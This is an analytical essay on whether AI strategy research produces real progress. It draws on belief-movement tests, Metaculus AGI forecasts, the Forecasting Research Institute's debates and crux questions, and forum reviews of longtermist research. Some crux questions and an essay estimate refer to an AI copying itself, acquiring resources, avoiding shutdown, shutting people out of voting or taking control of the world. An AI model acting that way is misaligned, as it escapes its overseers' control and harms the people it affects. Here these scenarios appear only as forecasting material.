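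The bound covers even the strangest kinds of evidence, so the true chance is probably much lower. For someone who starts at one half, the same reasoning puts the 5 percent cutoff at a movement of 5. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated a long run of ordinary noisy signals, only 5 percent of rational updaters had a movement above about 0.65.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay bounds the probability of repeated swings. A rational updater at 20 percent has at most a 2/3 chance of ever reaching 30 percent, and from there at most a 7/8 chance of returning to 20. Ten such round trips therefore have a probability of under half a percent. By the same method, the strategist's swings to 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5 have a probability of at most about 4 percent. That would be fairly strong evidence against rational updating if somebody had named those turning points in advance, but nobody did, and almost any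 detailed path looks improbable after the fact.

### A signature for each reading

The three readings of churn predict different relations between movement and uncertainty reduction. All the records in this table are invented.

| Reading | Signature | Example record | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Movement without a gain in certainty | 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
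| Learning | Movement matched by a gain in certainty | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Missing facts | Little of either until the fact arrives | 0.40, 0.42, 0.41, 0.43, 0.42 | 0.001 | −0.004 |

The learner's record includes a reversal, and their advice would have changed more than once, so a tally of positions would count it as churn. Movement and certainty also match only on average, so a real learner's record will rarely balance this neatly.

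The signatures distinguish learning from the other two readings better than they distinguish saturation from missing facts. Perfectly rational people who had run out of arguments would stop changing their minds, so beliefs in a saturated field might be stable. If the key facts are missing, real people will probably overreact to the weak evidence they have, as the options traders did when the outcome was far away. Saturation and missing facts could therefore each produce either pattern until strong evidence arrives.

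The learning signature also doesn't show whether people learned from research or just from the news. Augenblick and Rabin note that people who miss some of the evidence still pass their test, as long as they respond properly to the rest.

### Where the measure fails

Published recommendations cannot replace probabilities in this test, because advice on a close call can flip when beliefs hardly change. A probability that goes from 0.48 to 0.52 to 0.49 reverses the advice twice, but its total movement is only 0.0025, which is 1/200 of the invented strategist's. The test is also weakest near one half, where the term (2p − 1) is close to zero. A person whose probability always jumped from 0.5 to 0.75 would be irrational and would still pass.

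Revised forecast dates, such as the AI Futures Project's, are harder to test than revised probabilities because dates have no fixed scale like 0 to 1. Suppose a forecaster's expected date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moves by five years. If their uncertainty has a standard deviation of 15 years, the variance is 225 square years, and the squared move is only 25. If the standard deviation is two years, the variance is 4, and the same move is far larger than a rational forecaster should expect. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however wild, could be very likely for some rational updater. Testing such a sequence therefore also requires the forecaster's variance, because a rational updater's expected squared movement equals the expected fall in variance.

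The median date of a forecast can be misleading on its own, as a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus shows. The question, open since January 2020, asks when the first "weakly general" AI system, one that is general by a fairly undemanding standard, will be announced. The news site The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. In February 2025 the median was 21 October 2027. It moved earlier, to 2 May 2027 by July and 19 April 2027 by the end of August, then back to 17 October 2027 by the end of October. In a 2026 reading it was 3 September 2027, seven weeks earlier than in February 2025.

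The median forecast ended up about where it started, but the range around it narrowed. In February 2025 the middle half of the forecast ran from December 2025 to March 2032, a little over six years. In the 2026 reading it ran from September 2026 to November 2029, about three years. If the forecasts followed a bell curve, the variance fell by about 16 square years, while the squared movements of the median add up to about half a square year. On this rough calculation, the forecasters' certainty grew far more than the movement of their median would explain, which is the opposite of what aimless churn would produce.

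The calculation is crude. The forecast has a long tail of late dates, so its median differs from its average. Some of the narrowing comes from time passing without the event, which rules out the earliest dates. The number of forecasters also grew from 1,523 to about 1,800, so the record doesn't show a single person updating. The crowd may have learned a lot or become overconfident, and we can't tell which from a single record. Augenblick and Rabin prove that even a tiny amount of movement in one record is consistent with some rational updater, such as a person watching a politician who has a small chance of a fatal gaffe each day and never makes one.

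The forecast for a more demanding "general AI system" moved much more, from June 2033 in October 2025 to November 2030 in the 2026 reading. The middle half of the forecast also narrowed, from nearly 17 years to about eight and a half.

The equality also requires the question to have one fixed answer. Whether slowing AI would help may depend on who is ahead, which safeguards exist and how governments are behaving, all of which change. Suppose a strategist is 95 percent sure that slowing AI would help now, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that the true answer flips. A year later, with no other news, their probability should be 0.95 · 0.9 + 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.86. Their uncertainty has risen from about 0.05 to 0.12, with a movement of only 0.008, even though they updated correctly. Asking about a pause that begins on a particular date would largely fix this, but the question may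 still never resolve, because people will see what happens with the pause or without it, not both.

### The records a field would need

To run the test, the same strategists would have to answer the same precisely worded yes/no questions on a fixed schedule, and somebody would have to publish every answer, including the unchanged ones. The schedule matters because people who speak up only after changing their minds give a distorted record. Augenblick and Rabin show that this selection does no harm if the final outcome becomes known and is added to the record, but many strategy questions have no such outcome. Asking each question twice within a few days would also help measure random error in the stated probabilities. This error adds excess movement equal to twice its variance at every step, so an error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points adds 0.02 per step.

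For forecast dates, the strategists would have to give a full probability distribution and its variance. A note of what prompted each change would show whether research contributed to it, which the numbers alone can't show.

Getting enough data is also a problem. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take six records as turbulent as the invented strategist's. Detecting ordinary levels of bias takes many more. In their simulations of people who overreacted about as much as the geopolitical forecasters, the test detected the bias 23 percent of the time with 30 records and 62 percent of the time with 100. The records should also be independent, and 30 strategists answering one question provide much less information than 30 records on separate questions. With only dozens of full-time researchers, the field would need a long list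 of questions.

Some partial records exist. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, published probabilities of AGI twice, with nearly the same people taking part. The earlier figures were 32 percent within 20 years and 73 percent by 2100, and the later ones were somewhat higher. That gives one change per question, and the two 20-year forecasts cover different periods because each starts from the date of asking. Some structured debates have also recorded participants' probabilities before and after.

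Metaculus tracks yes/no questions over time, including whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, which 168 forecasters put at 1 percent. A rational updater who starts at 1 percent has an expected total movement of about 0.01, so reaching a total of 3 would take around 300 independent questions of that kind. Augenblick and Rabin note a general lack of data about people's beliefs over time. Nobody seems to publish regular probabilities from the same strategists on whether slowing AI would help. The material on that question is mostly essays and recommendations, which the test can't use.

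## What structured debates and forecasting studies found

Forecasters have estimated how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, a question close to whether slowing AI would help. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has recorded people's estimates before and after debate and asked which future events would change them. Its studies contain too few answers per person for the movement test, but they do show how far argument alone shifts people who disagree.

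### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were experts on particular dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with strong records of predicting events a year or two ahead. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a four-stage process that rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

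The tournament's experts and superforecasters persuaded each other very little. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the report on the institute's next study, the median AI expert in the tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. For a lesser AI catastrophe, the figures were 12 percent and 2.13 percent. Experts also rated nuclear and biological dangers higher than superforecasters did, but the difference was much larger for AI. The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

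According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on them overall, so their near-term records so far give little reason to trust either group more about extinction.

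Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters gave only a 9.7 percent probability to AI benchmark results that occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account. They expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

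If strategists' views depend on missing facts, a surprise of that size should have changed some of those views. The tournament can't show whether it did, because participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Eight weeks of debate

The writer Scott Alexander suggested that the tournament's result arose because many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

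The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety and generalist researchers whom the institute expected to put the risk above 10 percent. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Both groups forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

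The sceptics read essays making the case for concern and put questions to AI risk specialists. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Average, start | Average, end |
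|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median estimate began 250 times as high as the sceptics' and ended about 170 times as high. The sceptics did not clearly move as a group. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and their average fell slightly while their median rose.

The only visible changes came from six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, and Rosenberg and colleagues list their reasons. Three cited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after the release of GPT-4 that spring, including one who went from 60 percent to 30. One had a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.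 So at least three of the six changed their minds because of the news rather than an argument.

Without a control group, nobody can say how much the debate contributed even to that. A similar group of concerned researchers who spent those eight weeks on their usual work would have read the same news and might have moved just as far. Participant selection also matters, because some people chosen for their extreme estimates hold them partly by chance and tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again. The tournament had no control group either.

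Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, which the institute counts as moderate evidence that they weren't misunderstanding each other. This favours the saturation reading, since people who understood the existing arguments still didn't find them decisive.

The saturation reading attributes churn to old arguments swinging opinion back and forth. If that were right, one would expect some swinging during eight weeks of going over those arguments, but the participants' views hardly changed, and the changes came mostly from events. The participants also spent 80 hours, or two weeks of full-time work, and much of that went to exchanging existing arguments. The result is fairly good evidence that another round of the same debate would add little, but weaker evidence about years of research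 that might produce new arguments or data.

### What the two groups disagreed about

Both groups in the study thought it very likely that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

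This is the opposite of what the missing-facts reading predicts, at least for the fact that people worried about AI usually treat as central. The consequences of powerful AI could still count as a missing fact, but people will observe them only after making the main strategic choices.

The disagreement was also narrower than it appears from the headline figures. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics a 30 percent chance, that within the next thousand years AI would lead to at least one of several very bad outcomes, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. The concerned group placed most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. But timing and the definition of catastrophe do not explain the whole gap. The median probability that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within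 a five-year period before 2100 was 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent among the sceptics.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from general assumptions about the world. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Further research specifically on AI may not change either assumption much. The sceptics did say that real demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour would make them more concerned, though theory had not.

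This made the search for cruxes the most important part of the project. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question, in this case existential catastrophe. The institute and the participants came up with about 250 candidates, most of them about events by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 and spent about an hour each on four. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

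Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. An average of this kind is bound to be small when two people expect roughly the same events, so it is weak evidence that the facts due by 2030 will settle almost nothing.

Suppose a concerned forecaster at 25 percent and a sceptic at 1 percent both think there is a 20 percent chance that testers will find such abilities. If they do, the concerned forecaster goes up to 45 percent and the sceptic to 3.4. If they don't, the two go down to 20 and 0.4. The gap is 24 points now, and it would become 41.6 or 19.6. On average it would be

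0.2 · 41.6 + 0.8 · 19.6 = 24,

exactly what it was before. Neither person's estimate should change on average, so the average gap can shrink only if the two people disagree about how likely the finding is (leaving aside cases where they swap places). Forecasting Research Institute makes a related point, that if a single question could close much of a large disagreement, the people involved would probably already disagree less.

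The 5 percent figure mainly shows that the groups don't disagree much about the near future in ways that matter to their estimates. That counts against the simple explanation that the two sides are missing facts, and that an event in the next few years will prove one of them right. Events could still change people's views, though. In the example, the concerned forecaster's estimate could nearly double.

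Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The institute thinks this is more likely because people trust their peers to have noticed something new than because they want to conform. Either way, if strategists track each other this closely, one person's revision can spread through a small field and look like several independent revisions. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public collection of data and code, includes each participant's forecasts under an alias.

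### How informative a question can be

The institute also measured how much a person expects to learn from a question, regardless of how that person compares with anyone else. This measure, the percentage of maximum value of information, is the share of a person's uncertainty about the main question that they expect the answer to remove. A question whose answer settled for certain whether AI will cause extinction would score 100 percent.

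The calculation uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that behaves much like p(1 − p). For a yes/no question with probability p,

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 at even odds and 0 at certainty. Let U be extinction caused by AI and c the event the question is about. The percentage is today's entropy H(P(U)), minus the entropy expected once the person knows whether c happened, divided by H(P(U)).

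The institute gives the example of a concerned forecaster with a risk estimate of 25 percent, who sees a 20 percent chance of some reassuring event. The event would lower their estimate to 6.2 percent, and its absence would raise it to 29.7 percent. The entropy of their current estimate is 0.811, and the expected entropy after the question resolves is 0.2 · 0.335 + 0.8 · 0.878 = 0.769. The expected reduction is 0.042, or about 5 percent of the forecaster's current uncertainty. At least half the participants in each group of the adversarial collaboration had a question that was 5 to 10 percent as informative as the final answer.

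Without dividing by today's entropy, every question would look useless to a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1 percent, because they have very little uncertainty to lose. A question is highly informative only if its event is reasonably likely and would matter if it happened.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether careful work could produce better questions than existing ones. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each gave a probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, then named events at successive dates, often 2030, 2050 and 2070, that were at least 10 percent likely and would change that probability the most. Interviewees could win $1,000 for one of the best questions.

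The researchers then used these interviews to write 75 precise forecasting questions. The top-ranked question about 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life. This would count as having happened if, for example, AI systems prevented 5 percent of adults in some country from voting in a national election.

Eight sceptical superforecasters who had taken part in the adversarial collaboration spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. They later rated 13 of the questions more carefully, along with ten popular questions about AI from Metaculus and the prediction site Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.5 percent of the time. Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but there were so few questions that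 the difference could easily be due to chance.

The comparison somewhat favored the interview questions. McCaslin and colleagues chose them partly because the same superforecasters had already rated them as informative, while they chose the questions from forecasting sites for the number of people who had forecast on them. Those sites don't try to find informative questions, so the researchers were not surprised that a deliberate search did better.

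One forecaster's answer also raised the ratio from about six to nine. This person gave the event in the top question for 2030 a probability of only 0.5 percent, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1 percent to 10 percent if it happened. That gave the question a score of 25 percent for this person, against an average of roughly half a percent for the other seven.

The base for these ratios of six and nine is also very low. The popular questions about 2030 removed a little over 0.1 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, and the interview questions removed about 1.2 percent. Choosing questions well looks like a productive use of research time, but none of these questions comes close to settling the matter for people who start out sceptical.

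Combining questions helps more. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction for every combination of outcomes of their four most informative questions. Their average estimate would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four alarming events happened, and fall to about 0.3 times that level if none did. Since their average in that survey was 0.94 percent, the worst case would take them to about 10 percent, still below the concerned experts' starting estimate of 17 percent in the same study.

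The 0.94 percent average was up from 0.25 percent in July 2023. Two superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their estimates by the following spring, one from 0.1 percent to 0.4 and the other from 1 percent to 4.2, while the other five had not changed theirs. The two had already been through the eight weeks of debate. McCaslin and colleagues think the cause may have been the events of the intervening months or the exercise of thinking through scenarios, but they can't tell which. If it was the exercise, it changed these forecasters' estimates in a way that debate had not.

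Eleven concerned experts also rated some of the questions, but only four to six answered each one. On average, the questions due by 2030 removed 0.63 percent of their uncertainty, and those due between 2050 and 2070 removed 5.9 percent. The difference is barely statistically significant, but it doesn't depend on any one question or person. Their most informative question, at 14.7 percent, was whether the world would reach 2070 without an AI system that is both generally capable and aligned, meaning it reliably does what people intend.

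This gives the missing-facts reading some support, but not in a way that helps a funder much. The facts these experts are waiting for can be learned in principle, but most won't be known for decades, by which time the choice about whether to slow AI will probably have been made. The sceptical superforecasters saw no such difference between early and late questions, so the two sides don't even agree that the informative facts come late.

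The two groups also found different questions informative. The question about aligned AI that the experts rated highly reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by only 0.37 percent. The superforecasters cared more about concrete harms, and they learned more than the experts did from whether specialists would judge extinction-level pathogens to be cheap and feasible. Five people who knew the concerned experts' views well tried to predict which questions those experts would find informative. For 2030, their rankings ran opposite to the experts' own, and a question picked at random from the bottom half came second. Some of this may be noise because the samples were small, but a funder seeking decisive evidence should probably ask the people whose minds it is meant to change what would change them.

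### From estimates of risk to choices about strategy

The institute uses "value of information" to mean how much a person's probability is likely to change, whether or not their choice would change too. The concerned experts said that the answer to the top question for 2030 would, on average, nearly double their estimates, from 17 percent to about 32 percent. For someone who favours strong precautions at either figure, that answer would have no value of information as decision theory defines the term.

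People can differ enormously about the risk and still agree about what to do. One sceptic wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, since both are far too high. People can also agree about the risk but disagree about a pause, because some think it would make things safer and others think it would backfire. None of the three studies asked participants whether slowing AI would help, so advice could have changed a great deal even though estimates of extinction risk stayed stable.

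Numbers also leave out much of what a strategist would use. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, another post on the EA Forum, argues that published forecasts on important questions rarely include a model of the world that readers could learn from. It rates the adversarial collaboration as the best of those it considers, because the report names cruxes and measures how much of the disagreement they explain. A debate that leaves everyone's probability unchanged might still improve people's understanding of which precautions suit which danger, and comparing probabilities from before and after the debate would miss that.

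In November 2025 the institute launched a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. According to a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, it surveys them about the future of AI roughly once a month. Because the same people answer each time, changes in the field's membership affect the results much less. Monthly answers can also show whether views shift after a new AI model comes out or in quiet months when only arguments are circulating. Two readings eight weeks apart cannot show this. The panel would be more useful for studying churn if it also asked about a pause.

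## What researchers and funders say strategy research has produced

The main evidence on whether strategy research has given anyone a useful idea is testimony from people who do the research, fund it or want to start doing it. Forecasters' probabilities can't show this. Most of the people testifying gain if others think well of the field, so their testimony deserves more weight when it goes against their own interest.

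### The 2020 stocktaking

Daniel (2020), in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, asked readers of the EA Forum to name major insights that the field had found since 2015. He wanted newly discovered ideas, not older ones that had spread. His examples of major insights were longtermism and the claims that humanity is a greater danger to its own survival than nature is, and that AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution and might not go well by default.

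Tobias Baumann, who counted himself among these researchers, answered that nothing since 2015 met that bar. He still thought the research was worthwhile, because most of its value lay in smaller insights and in refining and spreading older ideas. One of his examples was patient longtermism, the idea that philanthropists should invest their money and give it away much later. Robin Hanson had written about it in 2011, and Benjamin Franklin arguably put it into practice in 1790. Baumann also noted that people now considered many more causes than in 2015, and held more varied views on how fast AI would improve and how likely it was to be safe by default. His answer that nothing met the bar went against his own interest, while his defence of the smaller gains is what one would expect a researcher to say, though it may still be true.

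After a week of discussion, the participants still did not agree on whether one idea was new. Michael Dickens credited Philip Trammell with a new argument, that most people discount the future too heavily and patient philanthropists should therefore hold on to their money. Carl Shulman replied that people had discussed this since before effective altruism existed. When Trammell asked where, Owen Cotton-Barratt remembered Paul Christiano making a key part of the argument at a weekend event in about 2014, and Shulman remembered private correspondence from 2008 to 2012 and cited one of his own blog posts. Trammell read the post, thought it made a different point, and asked Shulman and Cotton-Barratt to publish any other old insights so that nobody would have to rediscover them.

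This way of counting favours the early years, because insiders can trace almost any recent idea to an earlier conversation that nobody wrote down. But an idea that stays private changes few decisions. A funder who first read the argument in Trammell's paper learned something from it, even if someone else had thought of it earlier.

Daniel's own answer was close to Baumann's. He saw no single major discovery since 2015, only broader shifts in opinion, and he was unsure how much research had caused them. For example, fewer longtermists seemed to worry about nanotechnology than before, but that could have been because AI became prominent rather than because anyone had found a good argument. He slightly lowered his estimate of the value of further research, and said he could easily be convinced that he had expected too much. A participant who posts as MichaelA suggested that the field's researchers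 probably had much less training than those in most academic disciplines, and that this might explain the weak results better than the questions themselves. If so, better-trained researchers could still make progress on questions that look exhausted.

Daniel thought the field had already made most of the easy discoveries, the kind one person could make alone, such as that the best charities do far more good than typical ones. Established sciences answer complicated questions through many specialists, none of whom knows the whole answer, and he wanted strategy research to work more like that. He preferred ten thorough answers to narrow questions over ten shallow answers to one large question, even if eight of the thorough ones proved useless, because others could build on the remaining two. The economic historians who estimated past growth, for example, presumably never expected their figures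 to be used in arguments about AI.

He criticised the field even though he mentored junior researchers and said he had benefited from a culture that rewards seeming clever more than achievement. But he proposed reorganising the research, and did not conclude that the field should shrink.

MichaelA also put the question to Ajeya Cotra, who helped decide where Open Philanthropy's money went and wrote research of this kind herself, including a well-known report on when transformative AI might arrive. She thought "major insights" was a somewhat loaded phrase. In her view, a few early arguments had swung opinion about which causes to prioritize, probably because the question was new, and she did not expect such swings to continue at the same rate. She listed work since 2015 on AI timelines, on how quickly AI might go from modest to overwhelming abilities, and on dangers beyond the scenario in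 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. None of it had settled its question, but all of it felt useful to her in deciding where to direct money.

Cotra's answer comes closest to the decision-theoretic measure, because she was making the choices and said the research helped. Her answer would be stronger evidence if she had named a grant that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. She thought the world should ideally invest much more in this work, but that few people could join quickly because nobody had broken it into manageable problems. A sudden increase in funding might therefore achieve less per dollar than past spending, even if past spending went well.

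### The 2025 stocktaking

Five years later, the forum user OscarD reviewed the academic collection *Essays on Longtermism* in *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?* (2025). He imagined a junior adviser looking for new ideas that could significantly change what a large longtermist organisation does. He found surprisingly few in the collection. The chapter that came closest to offering one asks whether we live at an unusually influential time, because if we don't, longtermists should perhaps invest far more of their money for later.

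He sorted the disappointing chapters into three groups. The first restated well-known ideas. The second started from moral or empirical assumptions he didn't share, for example that creating happy people has no value in itself. The third shared his assumptions but had little bearing on practical choices. According to the grades in his appendix, about a dozen of the roughly thirty chapters fell into the second group and about fourteen into the third.

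The second group weakens the result because OscarD dismissed those chapters based on his own convictions, and a funder with different convictions might find some of them important. The collection is also a poor sample of AI strategy, since only two of its chapter titles mention AI or machine learning.

OscarD offered three explanations for the shortage. The one he found most convincing was that such books exist to make a new field academically respectable, not to announce discoveries. He also thought that academics publish slowly, so the interesting ideas appear first in forum posts and working papers. The third explanation, which he called the "big-if-true hypothesis", was that the ideas are running out. He judged one book fairly weak evidence for it, and thought a proper test would compare many writings from different years and venues. Cutting funding for longtermist philosophy seemed to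 him a step in the right direction but possibly too hasty.

OscarD's examples of ideas that would have passed his test make the third explanation less likely. They include the 2022 persuasion tournament, which he lists with a "maybe", and recent arguments about unawareness, such as DiGiovanni's. Both came after Daniel's question, so by OscarD's standard the field was still producing new ideas in the 2020s.

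The commenter cb agreed that longtermist ideas are harder to find than in about 2017, but thought this book was hardly evidence of it. cb also thought people slightly overrate the fundamental ideas compared with arguments about the present state of the world. For example, the idea that future people matter is of little use to a funder until somebody also shows that we can predictably help them, and the danger of building a more capable "second species" matters only if we may be close to building one. OscarD conceded that important new considerations might still be easier to find through empirical work. This somewhat favours the missing-facts reading, because AI keeps changing and there are new facts to study.

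David Moss, another commenter, suspected that people were spending less time on these questions. He added that each hour of thought produces more when many others are thinking about the same things, so a field that shrinks by half could lose more than half its output. If so, low investment would explain the shortage, and cutting funding further would make it worse.

Jakob Lohmar, a third commenter, objected that OscarD had counted new ideas and undervalued the work of testing them. Suppose people propose ten new considerations, and a funder who acts on one gains 10 units if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. If two are right, acting on all ten loses 60 units and ignoring them all gains nothing. A critic who identifies the two gains the funder 20 units without proposing any new ideas. Lohmar thought that philosophers find it easier to publish mediocre new ideas than good objections,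 so there may be too little critical work.

The late-2025 post *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?* is more sceptical. It claims that every proposed longtermist intervention its author could find fails at least one of four criteria, and it calls the promise of patient philanthropy dubious, though Baumann and Daniel had both counted that idea among the main gains. Meeting all four criteria is harder than producing ideas, and the test leaves out a common use of strategy research, helping funders choose among existing projects.

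### Whether strategy is the bottleneck

Others think that a shortage of strategy holds back everything else. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argued in 2019 that work on existential risk most needed strategy research, which they defined as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal. They had an interest in this conclusion, because their article also explained why they were promoting a new organisation, Convergence, that would do such research.

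Their argument is based on an S-shaped curve for the total value of research at each level, from values through strategy to tactics. Progress is slow at first because the questions are vague and tangled together. It speeds up as each good result raises several new questions, then slows again when the remaining questions are conceptually hard, depend on unavailable information, or concern details. They placed strategy research early enough on the curve for extra work to be highly valuable, pointing to large open questions such as when AI might take off and whether civilisation could recover from a collapse. But questions can also remain open late in the curve because nobody can answer them, so a list of open questions doesn't show how far along the curve the field is.

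A commenter called Max believed that many crucial considerations remained undiscovered, but that strategy research had already found almost all the ones it reliably could. He expected strategic uncertainty to fall through work more like executives debating their company's plans than like Newton working out mechanics. He added that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable research within a few years.

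Convergence's next publications don't settle the bet. *Four components of strategy research* (MichaelA, Shovelain and colleagues, 2020) divides strategy research into its parts. Convergence Analysis later published a collection of "crucial questions for longtermists", meant as a research agenda and reading list. Both documents organise questions, and neither seems to contain a new consideration that would reverse a major decision, as Max expected. On the S-curve theory, though, researchers should be organising questions at the start, and Kristoffersson had warned that foundational work might take time. A few years of output can't refute the theory if it fits both a slow start and a dead end.

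Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, made a similar argument from the funder's side in 2022. He thought that a lack of strategic clarity, or knowing too little to tell which intermediate goals help and which harm, was a bigger obstacle in AI than in biological risk. Even people with the same motives and focus on AI disagreed about timelines, how hard it would be to make AI safe, and what success would look like. He called for "worldview investigations", thorough reports that each give a numerical best guess on one large question.

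Muehlhauser thought that single papers and blog posts of under 100 pages typically add little strategic understanding, and that he learned more from projects taking one to five years of full-time work. His main example was Saif Khan's series of papers on the computer chip supply chain. After five papers, he still couldn't tell whether Khan was making real strategic progress. At around the eighth, some two years in, he saw that Khan had examined most of the key premises and built a fairly solid case for a particular set of policies. This fits the returns curve that starts flat and then rises, and a funder who judged the series after five papers could easily have stopped funding it too soon.

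The hundred-page rule is only rough, since one of the reports Muehlhauser cited, on power-seeking AI, has about 27,000 words, or some 90 pages. He also had a reason to favor long reports, because his employer had published several and he had written one of about 145,000 words.

A commenter thought Muehlhauser was describing how research normally works, with many short papers adding up to a larger picture. Muehlhauser replied that this almost never succeeds when different authors build on one another's short papers, because much of the understanding stays in the first author's head. Daniel's proposed division of labour depends on that kind of building. Muehlhauser can cite Khan as an example of a single author, and Daniel can cite the growth historians as an example of divided labour, but the two cases may call for different methods. An argument about which policy to adopt is harder to pass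 on than a table of growth rates, which other people can reuse without knowing how its compiler thinks.

*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an essay that appeared by early 2023, adds that strategy questions had become easier to answer. Its author had once thought that most of them were hopeless because they concerned a distant future, and changed position for several reasons:

- Powerful AI might be only five to ten years away, and forecasting over such a period is much easier than forecasting over twenty years or more.
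- Large language models showed what the first very powerful systems might look like.
- If progress depended mainly on computing power, only a few rich developers could build such systems.

The author guessed that fewer than 20 people were primarily trying to combine such estimates into one overall picture, compared with hundreds working on AI safety.

Some of that new clarity did not last. The essay's list of likely developers did not include xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which soon joined the leading companies. In a discussion below the essay, the author put the time between unremarkable AI and AI that controls the world at a year or two. After further reflection, and apparently without any new event to prompt the change, the author replaced this central estimate with a range of six months to 15 years.

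The essay and the 2019 article also draw opposite lessons from AI being near. Rozendal and colleagues wrote that the sooner a dangerous event is likely to happen, the stronger the case for acting on one's current best guess, because strategy research takes time to become useful. AI's approach could both make research more accurate and leave less time to use it. In the earlier pause example, where a study of accuracy q adds 100 · (q − 0.6), suppose that AI's approach raises the accuracy of the next study from 65 to 75 percent. The study's value then rises from 5 to 15. If there is also a 50 percent chance that it arrives too late to use, its value is 7.5, and if that chance is more than two in three, its value falls below the original 5.

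Forethought's researchers took a similar position in *Which questions can't we punt*, writing that AI strategy had more open questions than people had time or capacity to study. As strategy researchers, they have an interest in defending the field, but their advice to focus on choices that cannot wait would postpone much of its work, including many questions about governing superintelligence and dividing up space. One commenter wondered whether Forethought should do strategy at all, or should instead focus on making sure that handing strategy over to future AI systems goes well.

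### How other fields measure research productivity

Economists can test whether ideas are getting harder to find without relying on anyone's memory. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use the equation

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

They measure research productivity by dividing growth by the number of researchers. The density of computer chips, for example, kept doubling at a steady pace, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so productivity has halved roughly once a decade. They found the same pattern in the other industries, products and firms they examined. *Draft for comment*, an essay explaining the paper to readers outside economics, points out that ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself imply stagnation. Chips kept improving because the industry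 kept adding researchers.

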